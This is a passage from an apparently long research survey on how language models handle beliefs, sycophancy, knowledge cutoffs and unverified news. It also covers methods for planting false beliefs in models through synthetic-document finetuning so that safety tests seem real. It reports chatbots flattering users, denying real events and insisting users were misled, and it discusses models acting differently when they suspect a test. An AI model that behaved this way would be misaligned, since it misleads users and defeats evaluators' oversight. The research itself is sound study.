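*Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests this and related skills. Its 13 tasks include judging whether a statement is true, whether the user or a third person holds a belief, and what one person knows about another's knowledge. James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions from it, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives their main results. Newer models (GPT-4o and those released after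 it) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For older models, the figure was 38.6%.

When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% for false beliefs, so they can evidently represent that a person believes something false. They also recognised false statements 91.5% of the time, so a lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain the problem either. Zou and colleagues observed that the models tended to correct the user's belief when they should have acknowledged that she held it.

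That habit suggests a different reading of the results. In ordinary English, "I believe the shop is open" is usually a cautious claim about the shop, and a listener who knows that it has closed should say so. The listener doesn't need to correct Mary, who is not in the conversation. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* found that telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 88%. Without that instruction, the models checked the facts in their written reasoning in 38.5% of cases, and their accuracy on false beliefs was 49.8% lower when they did.

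A later version, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), covers ten models and shows that their accuracy depends heavily on the verb. With "I vaguely remember", models were 50 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate when it was false. In both cases, the models were better at acknowledging an attitude that fit the facts, since someone who doubts a false claim is right. If the models were generally unable to represent false beliefs, the gap would not have reversed when the verb changed.

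The instruction is the strongest evidence for this reading, because it changed only what the models were told to do. The evidence from inside the models is less clear. The models attended more to false beliefs that they failed to confirm, but suppressing this attention restored only part of the accuracy, and only in some models. The experiments should also include questions whose right answer is no, such as whether the user believes something she never mentioned, because a model told not to check facts could otherwise do well by agreeing every time.

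The mistake still matters in practice. Zou and colleagues give the example of a mental health professional, who often has to acknowledge a patient's false belief to make a diagnosis. But a clearer question or instruction may be enough to fix the mistake, without teaching the model what a belief is.

### Separating evidence from flattery

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the evidence warrants. The usual test compares a model's answers before and after the user gives an opinion. This test cannot distinguish flattery from learning, because the user's opinion can be evidence, like the neighbour's report about the bridge.

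Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, address this by adding a third person. The models estimate how likely an outcome X is given some evidence E, under three conditions:

- The prompt mentions no opinion.
- The prompt says that a named person, such as Emma, believes X.
- The user says, "I believe X."

The outcomes concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The shift from the first condition to the second measures the influence of anyone's opinion. The further shift to the third is the influence of the user in particular, which Atwell and colleagues treat as sycophancy. They measure shifts in log odds, so that a change from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.55:

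user effect = ln[p_user / (1 − p_user)] − ln[p_Emma / (1 − p_Emma)].

Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.60 when the prompt states no opinion, 0.70 when it says Emma believes X, and 0.75 when it says the user does. The user's belief raises the log-odds of X by 0.69, of which 0.44 is a response to the opinion regardless of who holds it and 0.25 is specific to the user.

The table gives the shifts when each model stated one probability per question. The two parts do not add up exactly to the total for some models.

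| Model | Total shift | Third person's opinion | User effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The user effect was statistically significant in all six models, but its size varied greatly. It would raise a credence from 0.50 to 0.76 in the smallest Llama model, but only to 0.52 in GPT-4o mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Including the condition in which the opinion is Emma's also changes the models' ranking. By total shift, GPT-4o mini looks more sycophantic than Phi-4, but most of its shift also occurs in the Emma condition, and its user effect is less than half of Phi-4's.

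The comparison with Emma is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues expected that mentioning Emma's opinion would itself hint at the user's view. If so, some of the response to Emma is also sycophancy, and the comparison understates the effect. The comparison can also overstate sycophancy, because a user may know more than Emma does, particularly about the user's own life, and giving the user's word more weight on such matters is not sycophancy.

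### Whether flattery makes models less Bayesian

A second measure compares each model's answer with the posterior calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods, as Pal and colleagues did with patient records. Atwell and colleagues then check whether the user's opinion moves the answer away from that posterior.

Typical errors were already between 0.20 and 0.45 before the user gave an opinion, and the opinion changed them by less than 0.06 on average in either direction. Atwell and colleagues therefore separate answers that started too high from those that started too low. The error increased when the user's opinion raised an answer that was already too high, but usually fell when the opinion raised an answer that was too low. They describe the second result as being right for the wrong reason.

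The first of these results follows from how they select the cases. If the calculated posterior is 0.60 and a model's estimate is 0.70, any upward shift must increase the error. The standard is also flawed because the calculated posterior takes account of E but not of the opinion, so a model that correctly treated the user's view as weak evidence for X would count as making an error. The user effect is therefore the better guide to sycophancy. The calculation could easily include the opinion, though, if the model also estimated how likely the user would be to hold it if X were true and if X were false.

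Training can reduce the user effect, though not always in a desirable way. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own answers that came closest to Bayes' theorem, using the same answer for all three conditions. The user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the response to the opinion of a third person, Emma, rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The model had mostly learned to follow Emma as well. A second method, rewarding the more Bayesian of two candidate answers, reduced the user effect to 0.408 and raised the response to Emma to 0.294. Both methods reduced the average distance from the calculated posterior.

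If some opinions deserve weight, a model should not aim to give the same answer in all three conditions. A better test would vary the evidence the speaker has. In one version, the user has a letter from the regulator about her drug, and in another, she is guessing from an empty shelf at the pharmacy. Emma would appear in the same two situations. A model that treats opinions as evidence should shift its answer much more for the letter than for the guess, and in each case about equally for Emma and the user. A sycophantic model would shift its answer nearly as much for the user's guess as for her letter.

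## Claims about events after the training data end

When a user says that regulators withdrew her drug this week, a model without a search tool can't check the claim, because its training data ended months or years ago, on a date called its knowledge cutoff. Everyone who talks to a model does so after its cutoff, so recent news is probably the most common kind of claim that a model can't check. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 among the company's most recent models. Haiku 4.5's training data end in July 2025, 14 months earlier, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

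The absence of reports in a model's training data is evidence against a major event only if the event would have happened before the cutoff. If soldiers had captured a foreign president two years before the cutoff, the data would contain thousands of articles about it, so a model that has seen none should be almost certain that it didn't happen. The data would contain no reports of a capture after the cutoff, whether or not one took place.

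Suppose a model gives such a capture a probability of 0.02, and people are 20 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did happen than if it didn't. A user's question should then raise the probability to about 0.29. But if the model wrongly places the event before its cutoff and expects its data to cover 99% of such captures, the event's absence from the data lowers the probability to 0.0002, and the question raises it only to 0.004. A mistake about dates can thus make it seem reasonable to deny the claim when the model should search for evidence.

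### Where a model's knowledge ends

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week. A typical question asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. Another model scored the answers, and an algorithm looked for dates after which the scores suddenly dropped. The last column of the table shows how often each model declined to answer questions about events after the last drop in its scores.

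| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
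| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Most of these models placed their cutoff too early. One likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for years, so the training data contain relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. The date that gpt-oss-120b gave is also the one OpenAI published for GPT-3.5, so it may have repeated text about the older model. Despite its early estimate, gpt-oss-120b still tried to answer about two thirds of the questions about events after its measured drop in accuracy, and most of those answers were wrong.

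One of Claude Sonnet 4's two drops came in February 2023, when a dozen models from eight other companies also dropped. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a double drop like this reflects separate phases of training, but a shared cause seems more likely, such as a change in the questions or in the public web text that all these companies use.

A model can also refuse to answer a question when it has the relevant knowledge. GPT-4o normally said it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it gave the correct date, 15 November, when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023. They caution that it may have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

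### What year a model takes it to be

A model that knew today's date could work out how much time has passed since its training data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests which year a model treats as the present in two ways. The first is to ask for the current year. The second uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a future year, it should predict "will". The paper defines the implied present as the first year for which present and future verbs are together more likely than past ones.

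In 13 models not trained for conversation, the year implied by tense differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. Direct questions worked badly at that stage. The two OLMo2 models gave average answers between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage of training. After training on conversations, both always answered 2023, the most common year in those conversations.

The researchers then stated a different year in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo2 model trained to use such prompts gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Of the models prompted this way, Qwen3.5-27B matched tenses most often, at 53.3%, and it always gave the stated year when asked. Editing the network's weights could change either the answers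 or the tenses, but no edit changed both.

So a model can give today's date correctly and still write as if this year were in the future. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because the test requires an exact match and most of the years tested are far from the present, while a model in use usually has to move forward by only a year or two. The small model's tenses switched at 2029 when the prompt gave the year as 2029, but at 2024 when the prompt gave it as 2041.

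### True and invented news

A model that knows it has missed a year of news still has little to help it tell true reports from invented ones. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 40 true claims about events after its cutoff and 240 false claims that GPT-4o wrote about the same events. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, and its ratings averaged 4.03 for true claims and 3.25 for false ones. The difference shrank from 0.77 points to 0.28 when Guo and colleagues counted only the false claims for which the model reported no factual basis.

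A short briefing on common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear, widened the overall difference to 2.06 points. The briefing included a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. This reminder mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which began to doubt true claims when given only the list of strategies, and so became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

These results may not carry over to a user's report of a drug withdrawal. One language model generated all the false claims, so the briefing may have helped partly by drawing attention to that model's style. GPT-4o-mini also answered as a series of simulated American adults, so its ratings may reflect its predictions of what people believe.

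### Forecasts before and after a news item

A model that accepts a piece of news should also revise what it expects to happen next. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a benchmark called EvolveCast to test whether models do this. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had at least 100 human forecasts. For each comment a forecaster left on a question, the researchers searched the previous week's news and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

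A model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 as of the day the question opened, then again as of the day of the article, with a short extract from the article in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's rating with the change in the human crowd's forecast between the same two days. They did not use the eventual outcome as the benchmark, because a forecaster can be right to give a 30% chance to something that later happens.

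They conclude that models often move in the right direction but not far enough, but their figures support a weaker claim. In the six models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the direction of the shift (up, down or unchanged) matched the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing would match in a third. When asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The rating scale probably explains some of the difference. A crowd that goes from 62% to 63% has moved up, but a model that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10 can't express a change that small.

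The evidence that models shift their forecasts too little is also indirect. A model's shift typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 percentage points, but this figure is based on squared errors, which are the same whether the model moved too little or too much. Better evidence is that the two larger reasoning models, when asked outright, too often answered that the forecast should stay where it was.

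The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the crowd's shift reflects everything that happened after the question opened, while the model reads about only one event. But the best model's agreement on the outright question fell from 49% to 44% when the models were given all the collected news in order, though this should have helped. Models of this size are now a poor guide to the strongest ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on those.

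### Real events that models denied

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had done so. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

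Perplexity told WIRED that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. The second statement is true and compatible with his capture in January. Both chatbots treated a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing had happened, and told a correctly informed user that she had probably been misled. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT kept defending its denial against a user's corrections.

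Other cases concern the date itself. In November 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model rejected his claim that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accused him of trickery until it could search. Some doubt was reasonable, since users do try to trick models, but a released model should expect the date to be later than the end of its training data.

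*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from the same month, describes a less obvious case. The writer used Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events. In the summary of its reasoning that Google displays, the model treated the nonfiction text as "a purely fictional scenario".

### What search tools changed

A model can verify a claim by searching the web, but it doesn't always search. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again. It searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that the first failure came from inconsistent decisions about when to search, not just from old training data. Searching costs money and takes time, so companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need it, and they don't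 disclose how these systems work. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud.

If a model skips searching when a question looks like a hoax, it is more likely to miss a real event the more surprising that event is, even though surprising events most need a search.

A model may also search and then doubt the results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, gives several examples. Asked who leads the Department of War, Gemini found news from 2026 and described the articles in its reasoning as signs of satire or an alternate reality, but still answered correctly. According to the post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after treating the present as one large hypothesis. Such answers may rest on supposition rather than belief, and a user who reads only the answer could not tell.

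The mistake can also appear on web pages. msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) summarises WIRED's test and calls the raid "this fictional event", and The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* calls it "a fabricated scenario". It is unclear whether people or language models wrote these summaries. A chatbot that searches for the raid may now find them.

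### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, and PromptLayer's *What We Can Learn from Anthropic's System Prompt Updates* compares several versions. In late 2024, Anthropic told Claude never to call events unverified, alleged, inaccurate or rumoured, and to state its knowledge cutoff when discussing current news. Together, these rules came close to telling Claude neither to confirm nor to deny such events. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic replaced the statement about the cutoff with an instruction to search automatically. By April 2026, the behaviour rules for Claude Opus 4.7 began with a section named "search_first", according to elvec1o's unofficial comparison, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*.

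The current rules are harder to examine because Anthropic publishes only one version of the system prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with search turned off, according to its *System prompts*. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about the rest, it replied that its search guidelines are in separate, unpublished blocks. Claude may be wrong about its own instructions, but its answer is consistent with what Anthropic has disclosed.

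Developers can also describe recent events in the prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Claude's prompt mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, which was after the model's cutoff. This works for a few major events, but a prompt can't list every drug withdrawn from the market.

The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains narrower rules about unverified claims in a conversation. If a message implies that the user has attached a file, Claude should check whether the file is there. If a user claims that a song is old enough to be out of copyright, Claude should rely on what it knows about the song's date and decline if unsure. But if an earlier message gives a different knowledge cutoff, Claude should accept that it may be accurate, because users can switch models partway through a conversation. How far Claude should trust a claim thus depends on whether the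 claim can be checked and how serious a mistake would be.

The drug example shows the drawbacks of each general rule. Reasoning conditionally means telling the user what to do if the report is true, without accepting that it is.

| Rule | If regulators did withdraw the drug | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither confirm nor deny | The user may get no useful advice about her tablets. | The model does not endorse a false report. |
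| Reason conditionally | She gets advice at once. | She may overlook the "if" and stop taking a drug she needs. |
| Search first | The model can confirm the report and find the reason, if the news is online. | The model may find a correction, nothing at all, or the same rumour. |

Refusing to confirm or deny a report is consistent with the information a model has without search, and would have prevented ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid. But a strict refusal policy treats plausible and absurd reports the same way. Refusing also gives an anxious user no help deciding what to do next.

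Conditional reasoning is more useful when a claim is urgent, as long as the advice does little harm if the claim is false. "If your drug has been withdrawn, call your pharmacist before you stop taking it" is safe either way. But "If your bank has failed, move your money today" could start a run on a sound bank if people act on a false report.

Searching first is the best rule when the answer is online, but a model also needs a rule for when the search finds nothing. Suppose the user's report has raised the model's credence in a withdrawal to 0.5. If a search in the first hour would find only 30% of real withdrawals, an empty result should lower that credence only to 0.41, whereas an empty result the next day, when a search would find 99% of them, should lower it to 0.01. A model that finds nothing in the first hour should therefore still give advice that is sound whether or not the withdrawal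 happened, and suggest that the user check with her pharmacist or the regulator.

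## Telling belief from acting as if

When a user reports a drug withdrawal, a model that believes the report may give the same advice as one that only acts as if it were true. A later question can tell the two models apart only if the second has stopped acting that way by then.

The problem is most serious for researchers who deliberately give models false beliefs, mainly for safety tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so testers want it to believe the situation is real. If it is only playing along, its behaviour may show only what it thinks fits the story. Researchers therefore look for other signs of belief.

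| Sign | A model that believes the claim | A model that plays along |
|---|---|---|
| Remote inferences | Uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it | May use it only when the topic comes up |
| Challenges | Gives it up only for good reasons | Drops it when someone questions the act |
| Source | States it as its own knowledge | Refers to the prompt |
| Activations | Represent it like other truths | Show signs that it is false |

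None of these signs is conclusive. Someone skilled at acting as if a claim were true also draws remote inferences from it, and someone who believes what she read in the newspaper may still say "according to the newspaper".

A test helps distinguish models that believe a claim from models that pretend to believe it only if believers pass more often than pretenders. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a believer or a pretender. If 90% of believers and 85% of pretenders would pass, a pass raises the probability of belief only from 0.50 to 0.51. If only 10% of pretenders would pass, it raises the probability to 0.90. Experimenters therefore need to know how often models known to be pretending would pass.

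### Facts implanted by prompting, editing and training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. The claims fall into four groups:

- egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law,
- subtle ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air,
- false versions of events before the model's knowledge cutoff,
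- false versions of events after it.

Slocum and colleagues used three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, and they kept the most convincing one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit to change the weights that link a subject to a fact, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, and researchers train the target model further on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per claim, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

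They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and measure it on three axes. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in indirectly related tasks. For example, a model with the cake claim might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny, such as when it is told to look for errors in a text that states the claim, or debates another model for four turns. The third axis is whether the model's activations represent the claim as they represent genuine knowledge.

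| Method | Generality | Robustness | Truth probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High | Low | Ordinary probes classify most claims as true |
| Editing | Low | Low | Mostly unsuccessful |
| SDF | High, except for some egregious claims | High, except for some egregious claims | Ordinary probes classify most claims as true, and some claims also pass a stricter test |

One claim was that in August 2022 Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections, when they had rejected it. Both the prompted model and the SDF model first answered that the amendment had passed. The researchers then told each model that the answer came from another model with false beliefs. The prompted model corrected the answer, while the SDF model looked for the error elsewhere and repeated that the amendment had passed.

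In tests with Qwen3-32B on six claims, more reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference. The model switched between the false and the true version of a claim in at most 10% of its reasoning texts.

Remote inference is weak evidence of belief, since the prompted models used the claims widely and then dropped them when challenged. Robustness is better evidence, but a model that hardly changes its answers may be ignoring evidence against the claim. In one challenge, for example, the model was told that it had just been trained on something false, which gives even a believer a reason to doubt the claim.

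SDF models were not always consistent either. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. SDF models were also much less likely to state the implanted claims when given search results that described the true situation in detail. Search results supporting a false claim had a similar effect on the unmodified model, so authoritative text in the prompt seems to influence answers strongly whatever a model learned in training. This makes it hard to tell whether the SDF models were responding to evidence as a believer would.

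### A stricter probe

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the claims as true in both the prompted and the SDF models. But the prompted models abandoned the claims easily, so the probes may detect whatever a model is currently treating as true, whether it believes the claim or is only supposing it.

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a more demanding test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that were not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Because half of the implanted facts are true, the probe cannot succeed merely by recognising recent training.

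The probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all the SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The probe could not learn any single direction that separated these claims from genuine knowledge.

The model may still believe a claim that the probe detects. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on features that respond to whether something is normal. It also relied on a feature for hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. But the examples that activate this feature include a snail crawling around the moon and a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. The feature may respond to physical absurdity, which would make it a poor marker for a supposition about a drug withdrawal.

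### Models told to pretend

Slocum and colleagues created a model that was certainly pretending by giving it a prompt with a description of the false claim, a statement that it is false, and an instruction to pretend that it is true. This model scored well on open questions about the claim and on multiple-choice questions that included the true answer, so high scores on such questions cannot rule out role-play. When the researchers also instructed the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the pretending model's score fell sharply, while the SDF models' scores fell only slightly. The researchers take this as evidence that the SDF models are not simply pretending.

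This rules out pretence prompted by an instruction better than pretence learned in training. The pretending model follows an instruction in its prompt, which the second instruction in effect cancels. An SDF model has no such instruction, so if training had taught it to play a character who believes the claim, it might still give the character's answer when asked what it "actually" believes.

A second comparison used situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. Developers train models to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending should be less likely to give that answer. The pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. This is a fairer test of sincerity because it makes pretending harmful without offering evidence about the claim.

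Under this test, a model that doubts a claim can still look as if it is only pretending to believe it. Suppose acting on a claim gains 1 point if the claim is true and loses 9 if it is false. A model that aims for the best expected result should act only if its credence is above 0.9. With a credence of 0.7, it would sincerely consider the claim probable but refuse to act on it. To control for this, researchers could match each implanted claim with an ordinary fact in which the model has the same credence, and check whether the risk of harm affects both equally. Safety training can also distort the results, since a model may refuse to call a gas safe because the topic sounds dangerous, whatever it believes about the gas.

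Training a model to pretend had a different effect from prompting it to pretend. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations in which the system prompt stated that a claim was false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once that prompt was removed, the models no longer gave the false answer. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

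Warnings without an instruction to pretend worked much less well. The researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. Replacing invented people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones also made no clear difference. A person weighing testimony would consider both the notice and the sources, so the effects of SDF do not come from the model judging how reliable the documents are.

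### A model that accepts what its prompt states

SDF requires a separate round of training for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim in a specially labelled part of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the labelled part before each document. They then tested it on claims it had not seen in training.

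Their main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning, in the answer or the written reasoning, that it came from the prompt. They use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes the claim.

On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that do not cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000, so the higher figures may include some answers that cite it. On claims from two public datasets, the rate for answers that do not cite the prompt rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6 over the same range. The new claims in the main test were probably easier because they came from the same generator as the training claims.

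The rule about citing the prompt makes the measure oddly strict. If a model learned about a drug withdrawal only from its prompt, "according to the information provided" accurately describes its source and is what a careful model should say about an unverified claim. For events after the cutoff, the trained model did worse than SDF on every evaluation because it had no other knowledge of the events and tended to cite the prompt. This counts as evidence that it doesn't believe the claim, but it may only be keeping track of where the claim came from.

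The measure can also be too lenient in what it counts as belief. In one example, the prompt contains the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the model has to work out how much older Facebook is than Python, "based on this account". The model refers to "the given account" in its reasoning before answering 11 years. The judge, another language model, counted this response as belief, although a model that was only reasoning from a premise would be expected to respond the same way.

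When the claims were not about events after the cutoff, the trained model did nearly as well as models given SDF on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. It did worse on practical tasks, such as debugging code, because it cited the prompt more often. It was also less robust to questions that took the true fact for granted, and models given SDF for the particular claim did better in every category of that test.

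In another test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer. Across 80 claims, the original model maintained the false claim through both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, while the trained model did so in 47%, a large increase but still less than half.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. A response earned a point if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as the source. This raised the belief rate further, and the model maintained the claims through both rebuttals in 55% of conversations.

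Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward is almost the same as their measure, the belief rate. A model can earn the reward by coming to believe the claims or by learning not to mention where they came from, and the belief rate does not distinguish between the two. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, for example, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning.

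After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of new ones, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the label.

### Reading signs of falsity in activations

Because a model may learn to hide its source, Sutradhar and Roger also examined activations. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they make the model likely to produce. At each position in the text, they took the ten highest-ranked words and counted those that mean something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". They included Chinese terms because the lens often returns Chinese words for Qwen. The average count is the falsity readout.

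The table gives the readout averaged over layers 16 to 28, taken just after the model has read the claim and before it has read any question.

| Model | Claim in the labelled part of the prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on the same claim | False | 0.006 |
| SDF on a different claim | False | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept claims in the prompt | False | 0.013 |
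| Trained to accept claims in the prompt | True | 0.010 |

After a false claim, words for falsity appeared about once in every two lists of ten in the original model and almost never in the trained model. Sutradhar and Roger had fitted the lens to the original model, and training might have changed how the activations represent falsity, so they repeated the measurement with lenses fitted to the trained models. The results were much the same.

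For another set of false statements, the trained models' readout was between 0.31 and 0.34 when the statements appeared in the system prompt without the label, but at most 0.01 with it. The models could therefore still represent a statement as false, and the label suppressed this. The label may work like the name of a trusted source, or like "once upon a time", since a reader absorbed in a story does not keep thinking that each sentence is false.

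A low readout is therefore evidence against silent rejection, but it doesn't show whether the model believes the claim or only supposes it. Comparing it with the readout for the original model when a user tells it to suppose the claim would be useful. If that readout were also close to zero, the measure could not distinguish supposition from belief.

The readout did not reliably predict behaviour either. Before reinforcement learning, it had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the trained model maintained a claim through the rebuttals. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model more often abandoned claims with more signs of falsity. This is the expected direction, but it appears only in the model whose training rewarded something close to the belief rate.

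### Predicting what a persona believes

A language model might also role-play without being instructed to. Developers train a network to answer as a particular assistant, its persona. On one view, the network becomes that assistant. On another, it predicts what the assistant would say, much as it might predict a character's next line in a novel. In that case, the network could represent a claim as false and still assert it because the assistant believes it.

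*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), using about 20,000 documents that say Qwen3 holds a certain belief and make clear that the belief is false. A network that predicts its persona should assert the falsehood when its system prompt calls it Qwen, but not when the prompt calls it Claude. If the network is simply the assistant, it should answer correctly under either name, because it has learned from the documents that the belief is false.

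For most harmless errors, such as a mistake about the chemical role of lipoic acid, the model asserted the falsehood more often when prompted as Qwen than when prompted as Claude or given no system prompt. An instruction to role-play Qwen had the strongest effect. The model adopted an error much less when it could harm a user, such as a mistake about when a toxic compound forms. When the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data, the model accepted that Qwen held the false belief but did not assert the falsehood itself.

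Reasoning also slowed the growth of the false belief. In one comparison, the belief reached a given strength within 500 training steps when the model answered directly, but took more than 3,000 when it reasoned first. One would expect this if the model still had access to the truth and reasoning helped the model recall it.

The same method can test whether a model is pretending not to know something. The researchers trained the model on true facts from 2025 and on documents stating that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. Before this training, the model declined to answer 36% to 56% of questions about these facts because of its knowledge cutoff. Afterwards, it declined none without a system prompt, 2% as Claude, 5% with a short prompt that called it Qwen, and 17% when told to role-play Qwen. The few extra refusals as Qwen may be weak evidence that the model was playing a character who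 could not know the answers.

The post treats the findings as mainly negative, because the model was often sure that Qwen held a false belief and still did not assert that belief. The effect may also simply be ordinary instruction-following, if "You are Qwen3" works as an instruction to behave as the documents describe. The post suggests training the model to think it is Qwen and then testing it without a system prompt. One exception to the pattern was the false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which appeared as often under the name Claude as under Qwen, perhaps because it was already a common misconception.

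### Whether stable acting-as-if is belief

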